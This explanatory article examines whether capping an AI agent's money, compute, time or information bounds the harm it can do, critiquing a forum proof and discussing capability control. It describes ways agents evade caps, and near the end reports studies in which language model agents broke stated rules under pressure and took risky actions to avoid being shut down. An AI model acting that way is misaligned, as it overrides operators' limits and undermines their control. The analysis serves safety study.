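# Limiting an AI Agent's Resources to Limit the Harm It Can Do

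## What it means to cap an agent's resources

A resource cap is an enforced upper limit on how much energy, computing power, time, money or information an artificial agent can use. Operators mostly set such limits to control costs, but in AI safety they are also meant to limit harm. If an agent needs resources to do damage, then an agent with few resources can do only a little damage, whatever its goals are and however badly its designers have misjudged them. Part of the appeal is that operators can apply the limit without understanding the agent's reasoning. Whether the argument holds depends on the resource, how the operator enforces the limit, and what the agent can obtain once it is running.

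An office might use a purchasing assistant, a program that orders supplies using a language model. Its operator gives it a payment card with a $500 limit, a compute quota of two million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and a session that ends after one hour. With these limits, the assistant can't place a $5,000 order on that card, read every supplier's catalogue in the country or haggle for weeks.

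The assistant can still do a good deal within these limits. It can accept a supplier's offer of thirty days' credit and commit the office to a $5,000 purchase without using the card. It can cancel an order that a colleague placed last month, which costs nothing. It can paste the office's banking details into a stranger's web form, using a few dozen tokens. Just before the session closes, it can agree to a delivery that arrives a week later. The assistant could therefore cost the office more than $500 even if every limit worked as intended.

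### Resources, accessible resources and harm

A *resource* is anything an agent uses to act and can have more or less of. Most resources have an obvious unit, such as the kilowatt-hour or the dollar. Information is measured in bits, but the number of bits is a poor guide to how useful the information is. For example, a four-digit PIN holds only about thirteen bits but can unlock a phone.

A spending limit is a cap only if something enforces it, such as a card issuer that declines any payment that would take the assistant's spending past $500. An instruction in the assistant's prompt to spend no more than $500 is a request, which the model may misread or ignore.

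An agent's *accessible resources* are everything it can use, including what it can obtain after it starts. The purchasing assistant starts with $500, but its accessible resources also include the supplier's credit, any free trial of a computing service, and the labour of whoever answers its emails. Limiting the initial allotment limits the accessible resources only if somebody has blocked access to the others.

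*Harm* is the hardest of these terms to define. In *What is Harm?*, the Cambridge computer scientist Robin Young (2025) mentions physical injury, emotional distress and economic damage as competing meanings, and people weigh them differently. Anyone who claims that a cap bounds harm has to choose a scale, and a scale that suits one kind of harm may miss another. Dollars lost is a reasonable measure of the harm the assistant could do with its card, but a bad measure of the harm from a leaked personnel file. On any scale, the bound must apply to the *worst-case harm*, the most harm the agent could do with the resources it can reach. A cap that lowers the average harm without lowering the worst case may still be worth having, but it does not give a bound.

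### Stocks, rates and totals

Spending money or energy uses it up, so a limit on an agent's stock of either also limits everything the agent can do with it later, provided nobody adds more. A processor can be reused, and it can do 8,760 times as much computing in a year as in an hour. Limiting an agent to one processor therefore does little to limit its total computation unless somebody also limits the time. Passwords can also be reused, but they are harder to limit because the agent can share one and still have it, and the operator cannot take it back, only change it.

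Caps also differ in whether they limit a rate or a total. A heater limited to 1 kW can deliver 10 kWh in 10 hours, and more if it stays on longer. In general, a rate cap of *r* over a period *T* allows a total of at most *r* × *T*, so the total is unlimited unless *T* is limited too. This is easy to overlook with money, where a card limit of $500 a day permits $182,500 in a year. A cap on the total, however, permits a burst. An agent allowed 10 kWh could in principle release all of it in one second, at a power of 36 MW, unless the equipment prevents this. Which kind of cap an operator needs depends on how the harm comes about. Harm that accumulates slowly calls for a cap on the total, while a rate cap mainly gives someone time to notice and intervene.

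### What you don't have, can't leak

Chemical engineers had worked through much of this before AI researchers took it up. Dennis Hendershot, in the chemical engineering magazine CEP (2012), traces the approach to "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", a 1977 lecture by Trevor Kletz of the British company ICI. Three years earlier, a vapour cloud had exploded at Flixborough after a leak from a plant that oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that such plants held so much cyclohexane because only a little of it reacted on each pass and they had to keep recycling the rest, hot and under pressure. His remedy was to use so little hazardous material "that it hardly matters if it all leaks out".

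That reasoning takes the worst leak as given and aims to make it small, regardless of how likely a leak is. The plant at Bhopal, where disaster struck ten years after Flixborough, stored methyl isocyanate, a toxic intermediate that was convenient but not essential to keep in stock. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, if the operators had used the chemical as they made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank.

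Kletz also describes a rate cap. A long thin tube can sometimes replace a large reaction vessel. The tube's cross-section then limits how fast the contents can escape, and a valve can stop the flow. A tube with a 1 cm bore can in theory carry 1,000 tonnes a year. At that flow, closing the valve after ten minutes limits a leak to about 19 kg, but if nobody closes it, the thin tube only delays the damage.

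Neither engineer treats small inventories as a complete answer. Kletz called a low inventory an aim and said expressly that he was not proposing a ban on plants that need a large one. Hendershot adds that the same property may make a substance both dangerous and useful, as with petrol, and that any change that reduces one hazard will affect others. Limiting an agent's resources can also affect other hazards. For example, an assistant with a quota too small for it to read a contract before accepting it costs less to run but is probably more dangerous.

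Kletz also distinguishes a plant that is safe because the hazard is absent from one that relies on protective equipment. A water spray protects only if someone or something turns it on and the valves open. Many caps on software agents are like the water spray, because a server has to check each payment and refuse the wrong ones. A prepaid card with $500 on it and no credit behind it is closer to the smaller tank. The analogy is imperfect because an agent with an internet connection, unlike a tank of methyl isocyanate, may well look for more money or computing power.

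### Stunting and artificial stupidity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a version of this idea "stunting" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He starts from the difficulty of controlling someone who acts on your behalf. John Danaher, in a commentary on the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), compares this to hiring someone to find you a house. You cannot tell how many houses they looked at, and they will not have to live in the one they choose. With an AI, one can try to shape what the agent wants or limit what it can do. Bostrom calls the second approach capability control. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* lists stunting among its methods, along with boxing (restricting the AI's contact with the world), incentives, and tripwires that shut the system down when it crosses some boundary.

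Stunting means limiting a system's cognitive abilities or, in Bostrom's definition as quoted in *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), "its ability to affect key internal processes". Danaher's examples are slow hardware, less memory and restricted data. Resource caps only partly overlap with stunting. The purchasing assistant's token quota is stunting, but its card limit is closer to boxing, which in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) includes limits on sensors and actuators, the parts through which a system perceives and acts.

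Bostrom doubted that stunting would do much on its own. Too much of it leaves just another piece of unintelligent software, but a system that is stunted too little may find a way around its limits. Even heavy stunting doesn't stop someone else from building an unstunted system. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) repeats both points and recommends restricting what a system controls and knows, which would still cap resources, though different ones. The dilemma matters more for some jobs than others. An office assistant that buys printer paper loses little from a $500 limit, but it is much harder to set a budget that lets an agent do original research in biology without letting it do anything dangerous.

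In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed specific numbers. They wanted to keep an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities, at or below the level of an average person by restricting its memory, clock speed and electricity. They set the human brain as the ceiling for operations per second, citing an estimate of at most 10<sup>17</sup>. They favoured about ten million bits of storage, which Alan Turing had thought practicable for a machine that could pass as human in conversation. They considered anything over 10 gigabytes unsafe because roughly that much storage could hold an offline copy of Wikipedia.

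The first of these is a rate cap, so a machine that obeys it can still do any amount of thinking if it runs for long enough. Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that evolution did not optimise the brain's algorithms for computing, so a better-designed system might achieve more than a person with the same number of operations. The number of operations therefore does not determine how capable the machine is. Harm similarly depends on *leverage*, the harm done per unit of resource used, which a limit on the resource does not restrict.

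Trazzi and Yampolskiy also concede that a limit on the initial hardware is "not a real restriction" if the AGI can buy computing power online. As countermeasures, they propose a hard-coded rule against the AGI rewriting its own code, or encryption of that code. Both address self-modification, but neither would stop the system from renting a server. To the worry that the AGI might talk people into changing its code, they reply that a system with human-level intelligence would not be manipulative enough. This is hard to accept, given how often swindlers of ordinary intelligence talk people out of their passwords. They also acknowledge that a system under such heavy constraints may not be generally intelligent at all, and that their design offers no route to a safe superintelligence.

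### Bounding what a machine can do

With so many known difficulties, the continuing interest in caps needs some explaining, and Young supplies the fullest version of the case. A developer who wants an AI to avoid harm has to give it some description of harm, through rules, labelled examples or written principles. Young argues that no such description can be complete. Let *O* be the true verdict on a case, harmful or not, and let *I* be what the system's specification contains. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain the verdict is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information *I*(*O*; *I*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

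*I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*),

so that some uncertainty always remains. In Young's made-up illustration, people label 1,000 cases of medical triage with an entropy of 0.8 bits, the system's predictions capture 0.4 bits, and the other 0.4 bits are the gap.

Young only sketches a proof, and it depends heavily on its first premise, that *O* lies outside the system and so contains information that *I* lacks. This premise is nearly the same as the conclusion. Standard information theory gives the weaker result that *I*(*O*; *I*) cannot exceed *H*(*O*), and the two are equal whenever the specification determines every verdict, as it could for a short closed list of cases. Young's claim is still plausible for an open-ended world, mostly because of the examples. A triage system that could treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries might predict every medical outcome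 correctly and still be unable to determine which choice does less harm.

A second paper, Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), recommends supplementing the software that tries to define what a machine *should* do with physical limits on what it *can* do. These limits would work like a circuit breaker, which trips at a certain current regardless of what any program is doing. Young proposes hardware bounds on speed, force and operational reach, chiefly for robots. An agent may still be able to get around such a limit by persuading the person who resets it.

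Using the first paper to support the second creates a problem. A breaker works without any definition of harm, but claiming that it keeps harm below some level requires one. If people cannot fully specify harm, they cannot fully specify what a cap is meant to bound. They can still bound the current, the force or the dollars, and then argue separately about what those amounts could do. That argument also needs degrees of harm, whereas Young's framework sorts cases into harmful and harmless and leaves degrees as a possible refinement.

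Young describes the hardware proposal as ongoing work and a "conceptual agenda". Its open questions include whether a limit on force would reduce the ambiguity that the software has to handle, and whether limits on the available actions would make it feasible for a system to verify its own reading of its instructions, which Young reports is computationally intractable in general. The paper does not prove that a given limit on speed, force or reach keeps harm below a specific maximum. Such a proof would need a rule that gives the harm for each amount of resource used, and a reason to believe that the agent cannot get more of the resource than the limit allows.

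## The argument from limited resources to limited harm

"Bounded Harm", a post that has appeared on internet forums, offers a proof that an agent with few resources can do only a little damage. According to its theorem, an agent with a finite stock of resources *R* can do harm of at most *R*. LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, does not allow first-time writers to use AI-generated text, and its copy of the post carries a notice against work that language models wrote or heavily assisted. The post is therefore poor evidence for the experiments it reports, but its proof is still worth reading because anyone can check it without trusting its source.

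### The proof, line by line

Suppose an agent performs *n* harmful acts, and the first uses *r*<sub>1</sub> units of some resource, the next *r*<sub>2</sub>, and so on. Each act uses resources up, and the agent cannot create more, so

*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>n</sub> ≤ *R*.

Now let *f* be the harm function, which gives the most harm that an act can do with each amount of resource. The proof takes *f* to be *monotone*, meaning that it never falls as the amount of resource rises. Then

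total harm ≤ *f*(*r*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f*(*r*<sub>n</sub>) ≤ *f*(*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>n</sub>) ≤ *f*(*R*).

Since *R* is fixed, so is *f*(*R*), and the agent can never do more harm than that.

The post's list of acts contains every harmful act the agent could perform, and those acts can together require more resources than the agent has. For example, the purchasing assistant with its $500 card could waste the money on any one of a thousand different $500 chairs, which together cost $500,000. The list should contain only the acts the agent performs in a single run. The argument then applies to every possible run, including the worst one.

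The theorem also states a bound of *R*, but the proof establishes a bound of *f*(*R*). These are the same only if *f*(*r*) = *r*, and even then the units may not match, because *R* might be in tokens and the harm in dollars. Only *f* converts resources into harm, so a bound of *R* alone means very little.

Acts can do more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone. Switching off a burglar alarm may do no harm by itself, and neither may unlocking the back door, but doing both could let a burglar in unnoticed. For the total harm to be at most *f*(*r*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f*(*r*<sub>n</sub>), *f* has to give the most harm that an act can *add*, whatever the agent has done before. Unlocking the door then counts as a very harmful act, because the alarm might be off. This makes *f* larger and the bound weaker.

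The step from *f*(*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>n</sub>) to *f*(*R*) is sound if *f* is monotone, which is not true for every kind of harm. The problem is in the previous step, where the proof replaces many small acts with one large act.

### What linear logic contributes

The post's idea that acts use up resources comes from linear logic, which the logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. In ordinary logic, someone who knows *A*, and knows that *A* implies *B*, can conclude *B* and still have *A*. That is reasonable for facts but not for money. In linear logic, the implication *A* ⊸ *B* consumes *A* to produce *B*. If *A* is "I have $500" and *B* is "I have a chair", applying the implication gives you the chair but uses up the $500. Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014), in *A mathematical theory of resources*, quote Girard's summary: "While classical logic is about truth, linear logic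 is about food". Linear logic marks anything reusable with "!".

The proof of "Bounded Harm" uses only linear logic's bookkeeping, which prevents the agent from spending the same dollar on two acts. But it also needs *non-creation*, the assumption that the agent's actions cannot increase its total accessible resources, which linear logic does not supply. Whoever describes the world chooses the rules of exchange, and "$500 ⊸ $1,000" is a well-formed formula in linear logic. Any profitable trade has that form. An agent that could apply such a rule repeatedly would double its money each time without violating the logic.

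Programmers who build systems of several agents have to track each agent's budget and ensure that delegation doesn't increase the total. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose a framework in which an agent that delegates work must divide its own budget among its helpers, so that their budgets add up to no more than the original. They found no violations when they tested this rule on delegation between agents. The rule is hard to enforce because a computer stores a budget as a number, which is easy to copy. If a program gives three helpers the same two-million-token budget by copying the number, they can spend six million tokens in total. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore requires agents to transfer budgets rather than copy them, even in systems that run as several separate processes and may crash and restart halfway through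 a transfer.

Such a protocol can prevent helpers from creating extra tokens of the kind the software tracks, but it doesn't prevent a helper from gaining resources by signing up for a free trial elsewhere.

### Many small acts

The step from *f*(*r*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f*(*r*<sub>n</sub>) to *f*(*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>n</sub>) is valid if *f* is *superadditive*, which means that

*f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) ≤ *f*(*a* + *b*)

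for any amounts *a* and *b*. In words, one large act does at least as much harm as two smaller acts that use the same resources between them. The post assumes only that *f* rises, and a function can rise without being superadditive.

The square root is an example. Let *f*(*r*) = √*r* and give the agent 100 units. According to the theorem, it can do harm of at most √100 = 10, and a single act that uses everything does exactly that much. But the agent could instead perform a hundred acts of one unit each. Every act does harm of √1 = 1, and together they do 100, ten times the supposed maximum. Smaller acts make matters worse:

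| Number of acts | Units used per act | Harm per act | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

In general, *n* equal acts do a total harm of *n* × √(100/*n*) = 10√*n*, which grows without limit as *n* grows. This happens even though the agent meets every condition in the post: it has finite resources, uses them up, creates none, and has a harm function that rises at every point.

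The square root represents diminishing returns, which are common. For example, an agent that writes fraudulent emails probably does most of its persuading in the first hundred words of each one. Making an email ten times as long will not deceive ten times as many people, but sending ten short emails to different people might.

Other harms require an agent to concentrate its resources. Half the effort needed to break into a safe, for example, yields nothing. If *f*(*r*) = *r*², one act with 100 units does harm of 10,000, while a hundred acts of one unit do 100 in total. Here *f* is superadditive and the theorem's bound is correct. The same is true of any harm function that starts at zero and never becomes less steep. The original proof therefore works for harms that need concentrated resources but can fail for harms that an agent can do through many small acts, including many of those done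 by software.

### A bound from leverage

A different assumption repairs the proof. Let *L* be the highest leverage of any act open to the agent, so that no act does more than *L* units of harm per unit of resource. An act that uses *r*<sub>1</sub> units then does harm of at most *L* × *r*<sub>1</sub>, and adding up all the acts gives

total harm ≤ *L* × *r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *L* × *r*<sub>n</sub> = *L* × (*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>n</sub>) ≤ *L* × *R*.

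It no longer matters how the agent divides its resources, and *f* does not have to be superadditive or even monotone, but the bound requires *L* to be finite. For the square root, leverage is √*r*/*r* = 1/√*r*, which grows without limit as the acts get smaller. If each act must use at least one unit, though, the leverage is at most 1 and the bound is 100, which a hundred acts of one unit reach exactly.

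The bound is also fairly tight, provided that the agent can repeat its most efficient act with the same effect each time. Suppose this act uses *s* units, where *s* is no more than *R*, and the agent repeats it until fewer than *s* units remain. The agent has then used more than half of its resources at the highest possible leverage, so its total effect is more than half of *L* × *R*.

But an agent often can't repeat a harmful action, and then the bound can be far too high. Suppose the assistant can pay a $20 fee to cancel the office's booking of a conference venue, and the cancellation costs the office $8,000. The leverage is $400 of harm per dollar spent, so the bound for a $500 card is $200,000. To do that much damage, the assistant would have to cancel 25 such bookings. If the office has only one, and the assistant can do nothing worse with the other $480 than waste it, the true worst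 case is $8,480. That figure depends on what the office has booked and on what terms, so nobody can work it out from the card limit alone.

The main practical difficulty with the repaired theorem is that *L* depends on how vulnerable the world is to the agent's best use of each unit, including uses the operator has not thought of. A more intelligent agent will find more of these. Young's argument that nobody can fully specify harm is less of a problem here than for rules of behaviour, because an upper limit on harm does not require judging every case. But the operator still has to justify the limit, and a list of the harms that came to mind is weak justification.

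### Acts that cost almost nothing

Some acts do about the same harm however few resources the agent uses on them. For example, shortening an email that discloses an employee's medical history does not make it less harmful. Suppose each such email does $10 of harm, regardless of length. The leverage is then $10 divided by the number of tokens in the email. If an email can use arbitrarily few tokens, this ratio has no upper limit, so *L* is infinite and limiting the tokens does not bound the harm.

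Harm is bounded again if every act must use a minimum amount of the resource. If each act does harm of at most *h* and uses at least *c* units, the agent can perform at most *R*/*c* acts and do at most *h* × *R*/*c* of harm. This is the leverage bound with *L* = *h*/*c*. For example, if an email takes at least 50 tokens, the assistant's quota of two million tokens allows at most 40,000 emails and $400,000 of harm. If that is too much, the operator can deduct 10,000 tokens from the quota for every email, which limits the assistant to 200 emails and at most $2,000 of harm.

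This calculation depends as much on the $10 figure for *h* as on the price. If the assistant can attach the whole personnel database to a single email, *h* is far more than $10, and each of the 200 emails the operator allows could be catastrophic.

Leverage also becomes infinite when the operator overlooks a resource. Most acts use several resources at once, so the bound is a sum. If each dollar can do harm of at most *L*<sub>1</sub> and each token at most *L*<sub>2</sub>, an agent with *R*<sub>1</sub> dollars and *R*<sub>2</sub> tokens can do harm of at most *L*<sub>1</sub> × *R*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>2</sub> × *R*<sub>2</sub>. If the operator counts only dollars on the card and the assistant orders $5,000 of furniture on the supplier's credit, the assistant does harm with zero dollars, which no finite *L*<sub>1</sub> can account for. The operator has to count the credit too, or block it.

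### Resource theories

Non-creation also needs more careful treatment, because agents convert resources into one another. An agent might spend dollars on computing time and use that time to guess passwords. It would then have fewer dollars, but it is unclear whether it would have more or fewer resources overall.

Physicists have dealt with the same problem for energy, heat and quantum states. Coecke and colleagues define a *resource theory* generally as a collection of resources, a way of combining them, an empty resource (nothing at all), and a set of *free operations*. These are transformations that an agent can perform as often as it likes, in sequence or in parallel. A resource is free if the agent can make it from nothing with free operations, and costly otherwise. *Investigating the Global Properties of a Resource Theory of Contextuality* (2022) instead starts from the free resources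 and counts an operation as free if it turns free resources only into free resources.

The best-known modern example is entanglement, a correlation between quantum systems that has no equivalent in everyday objects. Two physicists who work in separate laboratories and communicate only by telephone cannot entangle a particle in one laboratory with a particle in the other, whatever they do with their own equipment. If somebody gives them an entangled pair, they can use it up to transfer a quantum state between the laboratories. Entanglement is therefore a resource for them, and their inability to create it follows from the operations available to them.

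To show that one resource cannot become another, resource theorists look for a quantity that free operations never increase. *Additive monotones for resource theories of parallel-combinable processes with discarding* (2015) defines this quantity as a number for each resource that reflects its power to create others. The technical term is "monotone", but "measure" avoids confusion with harm functions, which can also be monotone. If a measure *M* is 5 for one resource and 8 for another, no sequence of free operations turns the first into the second.

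Coecke and colleagues illustrate this with food. The resources are collections of apples and bananas, and the only operation is eating. Eating can turn three apples and four bananas into one apple, but not the reverse. Any price list with no negative prices gives a measure, because eating never increases the total price of what is left. Such a measure is *additive*, meaning that the value of two collections together is the sum of their values.

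Coecke and colleagues have physics and chemistry in mind, but their definition also fits a capped agent if the free operations are everything the agent can do. *M* then cannot rise as the agent turns its starting resources into an outcome. If the value of *M* for every outcome is also at least as great as the harm in that outcome, the harm is at most the value of *M* for the starting resources. This holds however many times the agent converts one thing into another, because no conversion can raise *M*. If *M* is additive, it assigns a fixed value to each dollar, token and hour, and the bound is the sum of each amount times its value per unit. These values play the same part as the leverages *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub>.

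An additive measure also limits rates of exchange. Coecke and colleagues prove that one can obtain at most *M*(*a*)/*M*(*b*) copies of *b* per copy of *a*. If a dollar is valued at 1 and a stolen account at 40, an agent with $500 can obtain at most twelve accounts, whatever method it uses. The hard part is justifying the value of 40, which requires showing that no available method can obtain an account for less than $40.

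A single overlooked operation can ruin such a measure. If the agent can obtain a dollar from nothing, as often as it likes, then an additive *M* must give a dollar a value of zero or less, and it no longer limits what the agent can do with money. In quantum theory, suppose physicists can apply any reversible operation and discard any system without restriction. Pure noise is then the only type of state they can also have in unlimited supply without making the theory trivial. An unlimited supply of any other state would let them approximate every quantum process, and nothing would be a resource any more.

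### Resources that do not run out

An additive measure does not work for things that an agent can copy. If one password can become two, then *M* for one password must be at least twice *M* for one password, which is possible only if the value is zero or negative. Coecke and colleagues contrast food with proficiency: two apples are more than one, but two people who have each reached level five in arithmetic still amount to level five between them. The appropriate measure for proficiency therefore takes the maximum instead of the sum. Similarly, a cap on information should depend on whether the agent has it at all, rather than on the number of copies.

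Other resources survive use without being copied. Coecke and colleagues call a resource a *catalyst* if it makes a transformation possible and is still there afterwards. Their example is squaring the circle, which means using a compass and straightedge to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. This is impossible, but somebody who already has one circle and its matching square can use that pair to square any number of other circles, by comparing the radii and scaling the square.

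A processor is a catalyst in much the same way, since an agent with only one can use it in each of a million acts. The amounts used can then add up to more than *R*, which violates the first inequality in the proof. Measuring the resource in processor-hours fixes this, because the agent can use each processor-hour only once.

Resource theories therefore do not prove non-creation for AI agents, because whether it holds depends on which operations are available. In a physics laboratory, the laws of quantum mechanics and the separation between rooms largely determine which operations are available. For an agent with a web browser, nobody has a complete list of them, and the list may change whenever a company starts offering free trials.

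### Bounding ability by computing power

For computing power, finding *L* requires some idea of what an agent can achieve with a given amount of computation. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) propose research on this question, with the aim of calculating upper and lower bounds on a system's cognitive abilities as a function of its computing resources. With sharp enough upper bounds, one could limit how much computation AI agents may use in a society of humans and machines, so that the humans keep enough control and the agents remain useful. Bounds could also help to decide whether a system has enough computing power to be "prepotent", by which they mean able to gain competitive dominance over humanity as a whole.

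A cap requires an upper bound, and upper bounds are much harder to establish than lower ones. One program that plays chess well is enough to show that a computer can do it, but showing that the computer can't requires ruling out every program that could run on it, including those nobody has invented. Critch and Krueger suggest starting with experiments that measure how processing speed, memory and parallelism translate into victories over humans or other programs in games. Such experiments are useful, but they measure what existing algorithms can do with the hardware, and a better algorithm may do more.

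When they wrote, Critch and Krueger knew of no satisfactory theory of rational thinking under computational limits. They discuss the "logical inductor", a 2016 model by Garrabrant and colleagues of a reasoner whose beliefs come to obey the laws of probability over time. But the model provides no upper bound on what a reasoner can do and no practical estimate of how much computation a task requires.

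Critch and Krueger also warn that publishing a limit on computing power may encourage people to acquire only slightly less than it allows, just as drivers tend to travel at or near the speed limit. The limit therefore has to be low enough that a system just below it is safe. Even then, limiting a system's ability does not necessarily limit the harm it can do. For example, a program too weak to win a game of chess can delete a database if someone has given it the password.

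### The conditions for a bound

A corrected version of "Bounded Harm" concerns an agent that uses several resources, with amounts *R*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and highest leverages *L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Its worst-case harm is at most *L*<sub>1</sub> × *R*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>2</sub> × *R*<sub>2</sub> + …, under these conditions:

- Leverage is finite. The harm that any act adds is at most the sum of each *L* times the amount of that resource the act uses, whatever the agent has done beforehand.
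- The sum includes every relevant resource, so no harmful act is free. Reusable resources appear in units that run out, such as processor-hours.
- The agent's actions cannot increase its total accessible resources. An agent that earns more than it spends violates this condition, and so does one that borrows or receives gifts beyond what the operator has counted.
- Something that the agent cannot override enforces the cap on each resource.

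## Harm that does not rise steadily with resources

The proof in "Bounded Harm" assumes that the harm function is monotone, meaning that harm never falls as an agent's resources increase. This almost always holds if the function measures the most harm the agent could do, but the harm it typically does can fall considerably when it gets more resources.

### Worst-case harm and typical harm

Let *W*(*R*) be the worst harm an agent can do with *R* units of some resource. With $500, the purchasing assistant can do anything it could do with $100, by leaving $400 unspent. The worst harm it can do with $500 is therefore at least as bad as with $100, so *W* never decreases as *R* grows. This holds for any goals and any level of intelligence, as long as the agent can leave resources unused.

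Sometimes the agent can't refuse part of what a bigger budget pays for. For example, an operator might set aside a tenth of every budget for an auditor who checks the agent's orders. A bigger budget then pays for more auditing, and *W* may fall.

Let *H*(*R*) be the average harm the agent does, given how it behaves with *R* units. *H* can never exceed *W*, but it can rise or fall as *R* grows. For example, an assistant with enough tokens to read its contracts will probably do less harm than one with too few, but its worst case is no better, because it could still skip the reading.

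### Agents that are about to run out

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how a small budget can change an agent's behaviour. The agent chooses an action at each step, and chance determines the outcome. Good outcomes add to its budget, bad ones reduce it, and the run ends if the budget reaches zero. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over a fixed number of steps, without being told to seek or avoid risk.

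An agent with a budget of *b* cannot lose more than *b*. An outcome with reward *r* therefore changes its total by

max(−*b*, *r*),

so a loss of 100 costs an agent with 10 left only 10. This is limited liability, which also protects the shareholders of a bankrupt company. The person the agent works for may have to bear the other 90.

The value of an action is then the average of these limited rewards, plus the average value of all later steps that the agent survives to take. Limited liability encourages gambling, while the later steps encourage caution. In one example, an AI assistant's budget is the patience of its user, who leaves when it runs out. The assistant has 10 units left and one answer to give:

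| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with 10 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant chooses the very detailed one, which can do the most damage.

With more steps to come, survival matters more. Suppose the safest action raises the chance of surviving the next step by *s* but gives up an immediate reward of *c*. Let *V*<sub>max</sub> and *V*<sub>min</sub> be the highest and lowest values of the remaining steps for an agent that survives. A low-budget agent will choose the safest action if

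*s* ≥ (*c* + *V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>) / *V*<sub>max</sub>.

For example, if *s* is 0.05, *c* is 8 and the gap between the two values is 20, the agent plays safe once *V*<sub>max</sub> reaches 560. Over a long run *V*<sub>max</sub> keeps growing, while the gap usually grows more slowly because an agent that survives has time to rebuild its budget. But the run may have to be very long. In the example of the impatient user, the assistant keeps giving the risky answer until it plans between 100 and 200 steps ahead. An agent with a large enough budget to absorb the worst loss at every remaining step has no reason to gamble or to be cautious, so it picks the action with the highest average reward.

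### A smaller budget and a bigger risk

A second example from Jarne Ornia and colleagues is a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The golden coin pays $10 half the time and costs $10 the other half. An agent with $1 and ten rounds to play should start with silver. Ten silver flips leave it with $11, whereas one golden flip followed by nine silver ones leaves it with $20 or nothing, an average of $10. With only three rounds, it should start with gold, which leaves it with an average of $6.88, compared with $6.50 if it starts with silver.

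An agent that starts the three-round game with $20 never flips the golden coin, because it would bear any loss itself. If the operator has to pay whatever the agent cannot, the two budgets compare as follows:

| Starting budget | Most the operator can lose | Chance of a loss if the agent plays its best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10 | 62.5% |
| $20 | $20 | 0% |

The poorer agent loses its first flip half of the time. If it wins, its best move is to flip gold again. If it loses that second flip, it is back to $1 and gambles a third time, which adds the other 12.5%. Cutting the budget from $20 to $1 halves the worst-case loss, but it turns an agent that reliably earns $3 into one that usually loses $10.

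Heavier penalties don't solve this, because an agent with $1 left loses $1 whether the penalty is $10 or $10,000. The designer can instead raise the reward for a safer action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues can guarantee that this works if the safer action and the dangerous one have no outcomes in common, but they have no guarantee for other cases.

Five language models were also given the coin game. With $1, three rounds and plenty of time to think, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold, and the two models without extended reasoning chose silver. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. When the prompt told the reasoning models to answer quickly, they chose silver even for three rounds, so in this case less computation made them safer. The test was informal, and its results are not claimed to be statistically significant. Gemini also reached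 the right answer for ten rounds through faulty reasoning, because it counted the full $10 loss in the last round, although it had correctly limited that loss in the three-round game.

The model has a single resource, known odds and an agent that calculates perfectly. It also treats the agent's budget and reward as the same thing, which suits a trader better than a program whose token quota isn't refilled when it succeeds. The purchasing assistant is most like the model in having a one-hour session. If its designer scores it only on what happens within that hour, the assistant has no incentive to avoid costs that come the next day.

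### Language models under pressure

Experiments with language models offer some evidence that scarcity makes agents less careful, though few isolate scarcity from other pressures. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, list time limits, step limits and small budgets among the reasons an agent may skip safety checks, because it cannot complete both the checks and the task. They gave agents tasks whose goals conflicted with strict rules. In one, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. When it found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, it booked a flight "as an exception".

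All five models that Jiang and Tang tested followed fewer rules under high pressure. GPT-4o's rule-following score fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its rate of achieving the goal rose from 0.609 to 0.690. The much smaller Qwen3-8B got worse at both, which they attribute to forgetting the rules. Asking GPT-4o to check its own plan for violations made the fall in its rule-following score slightly larger. But much of the pressure came from urgent wording and from tasks that no agent could complete within the rules, so these figures do not measure the effect of a smaller budget. Models also chose harmful tools more often under pressure in *PropensityBench* (2025), whose test scenarios include time limits and resource shortages. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a financial agent learned that it would lose its job if the company kept making losses, and most of the models tested turned to risky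 behaviour to avoid this.

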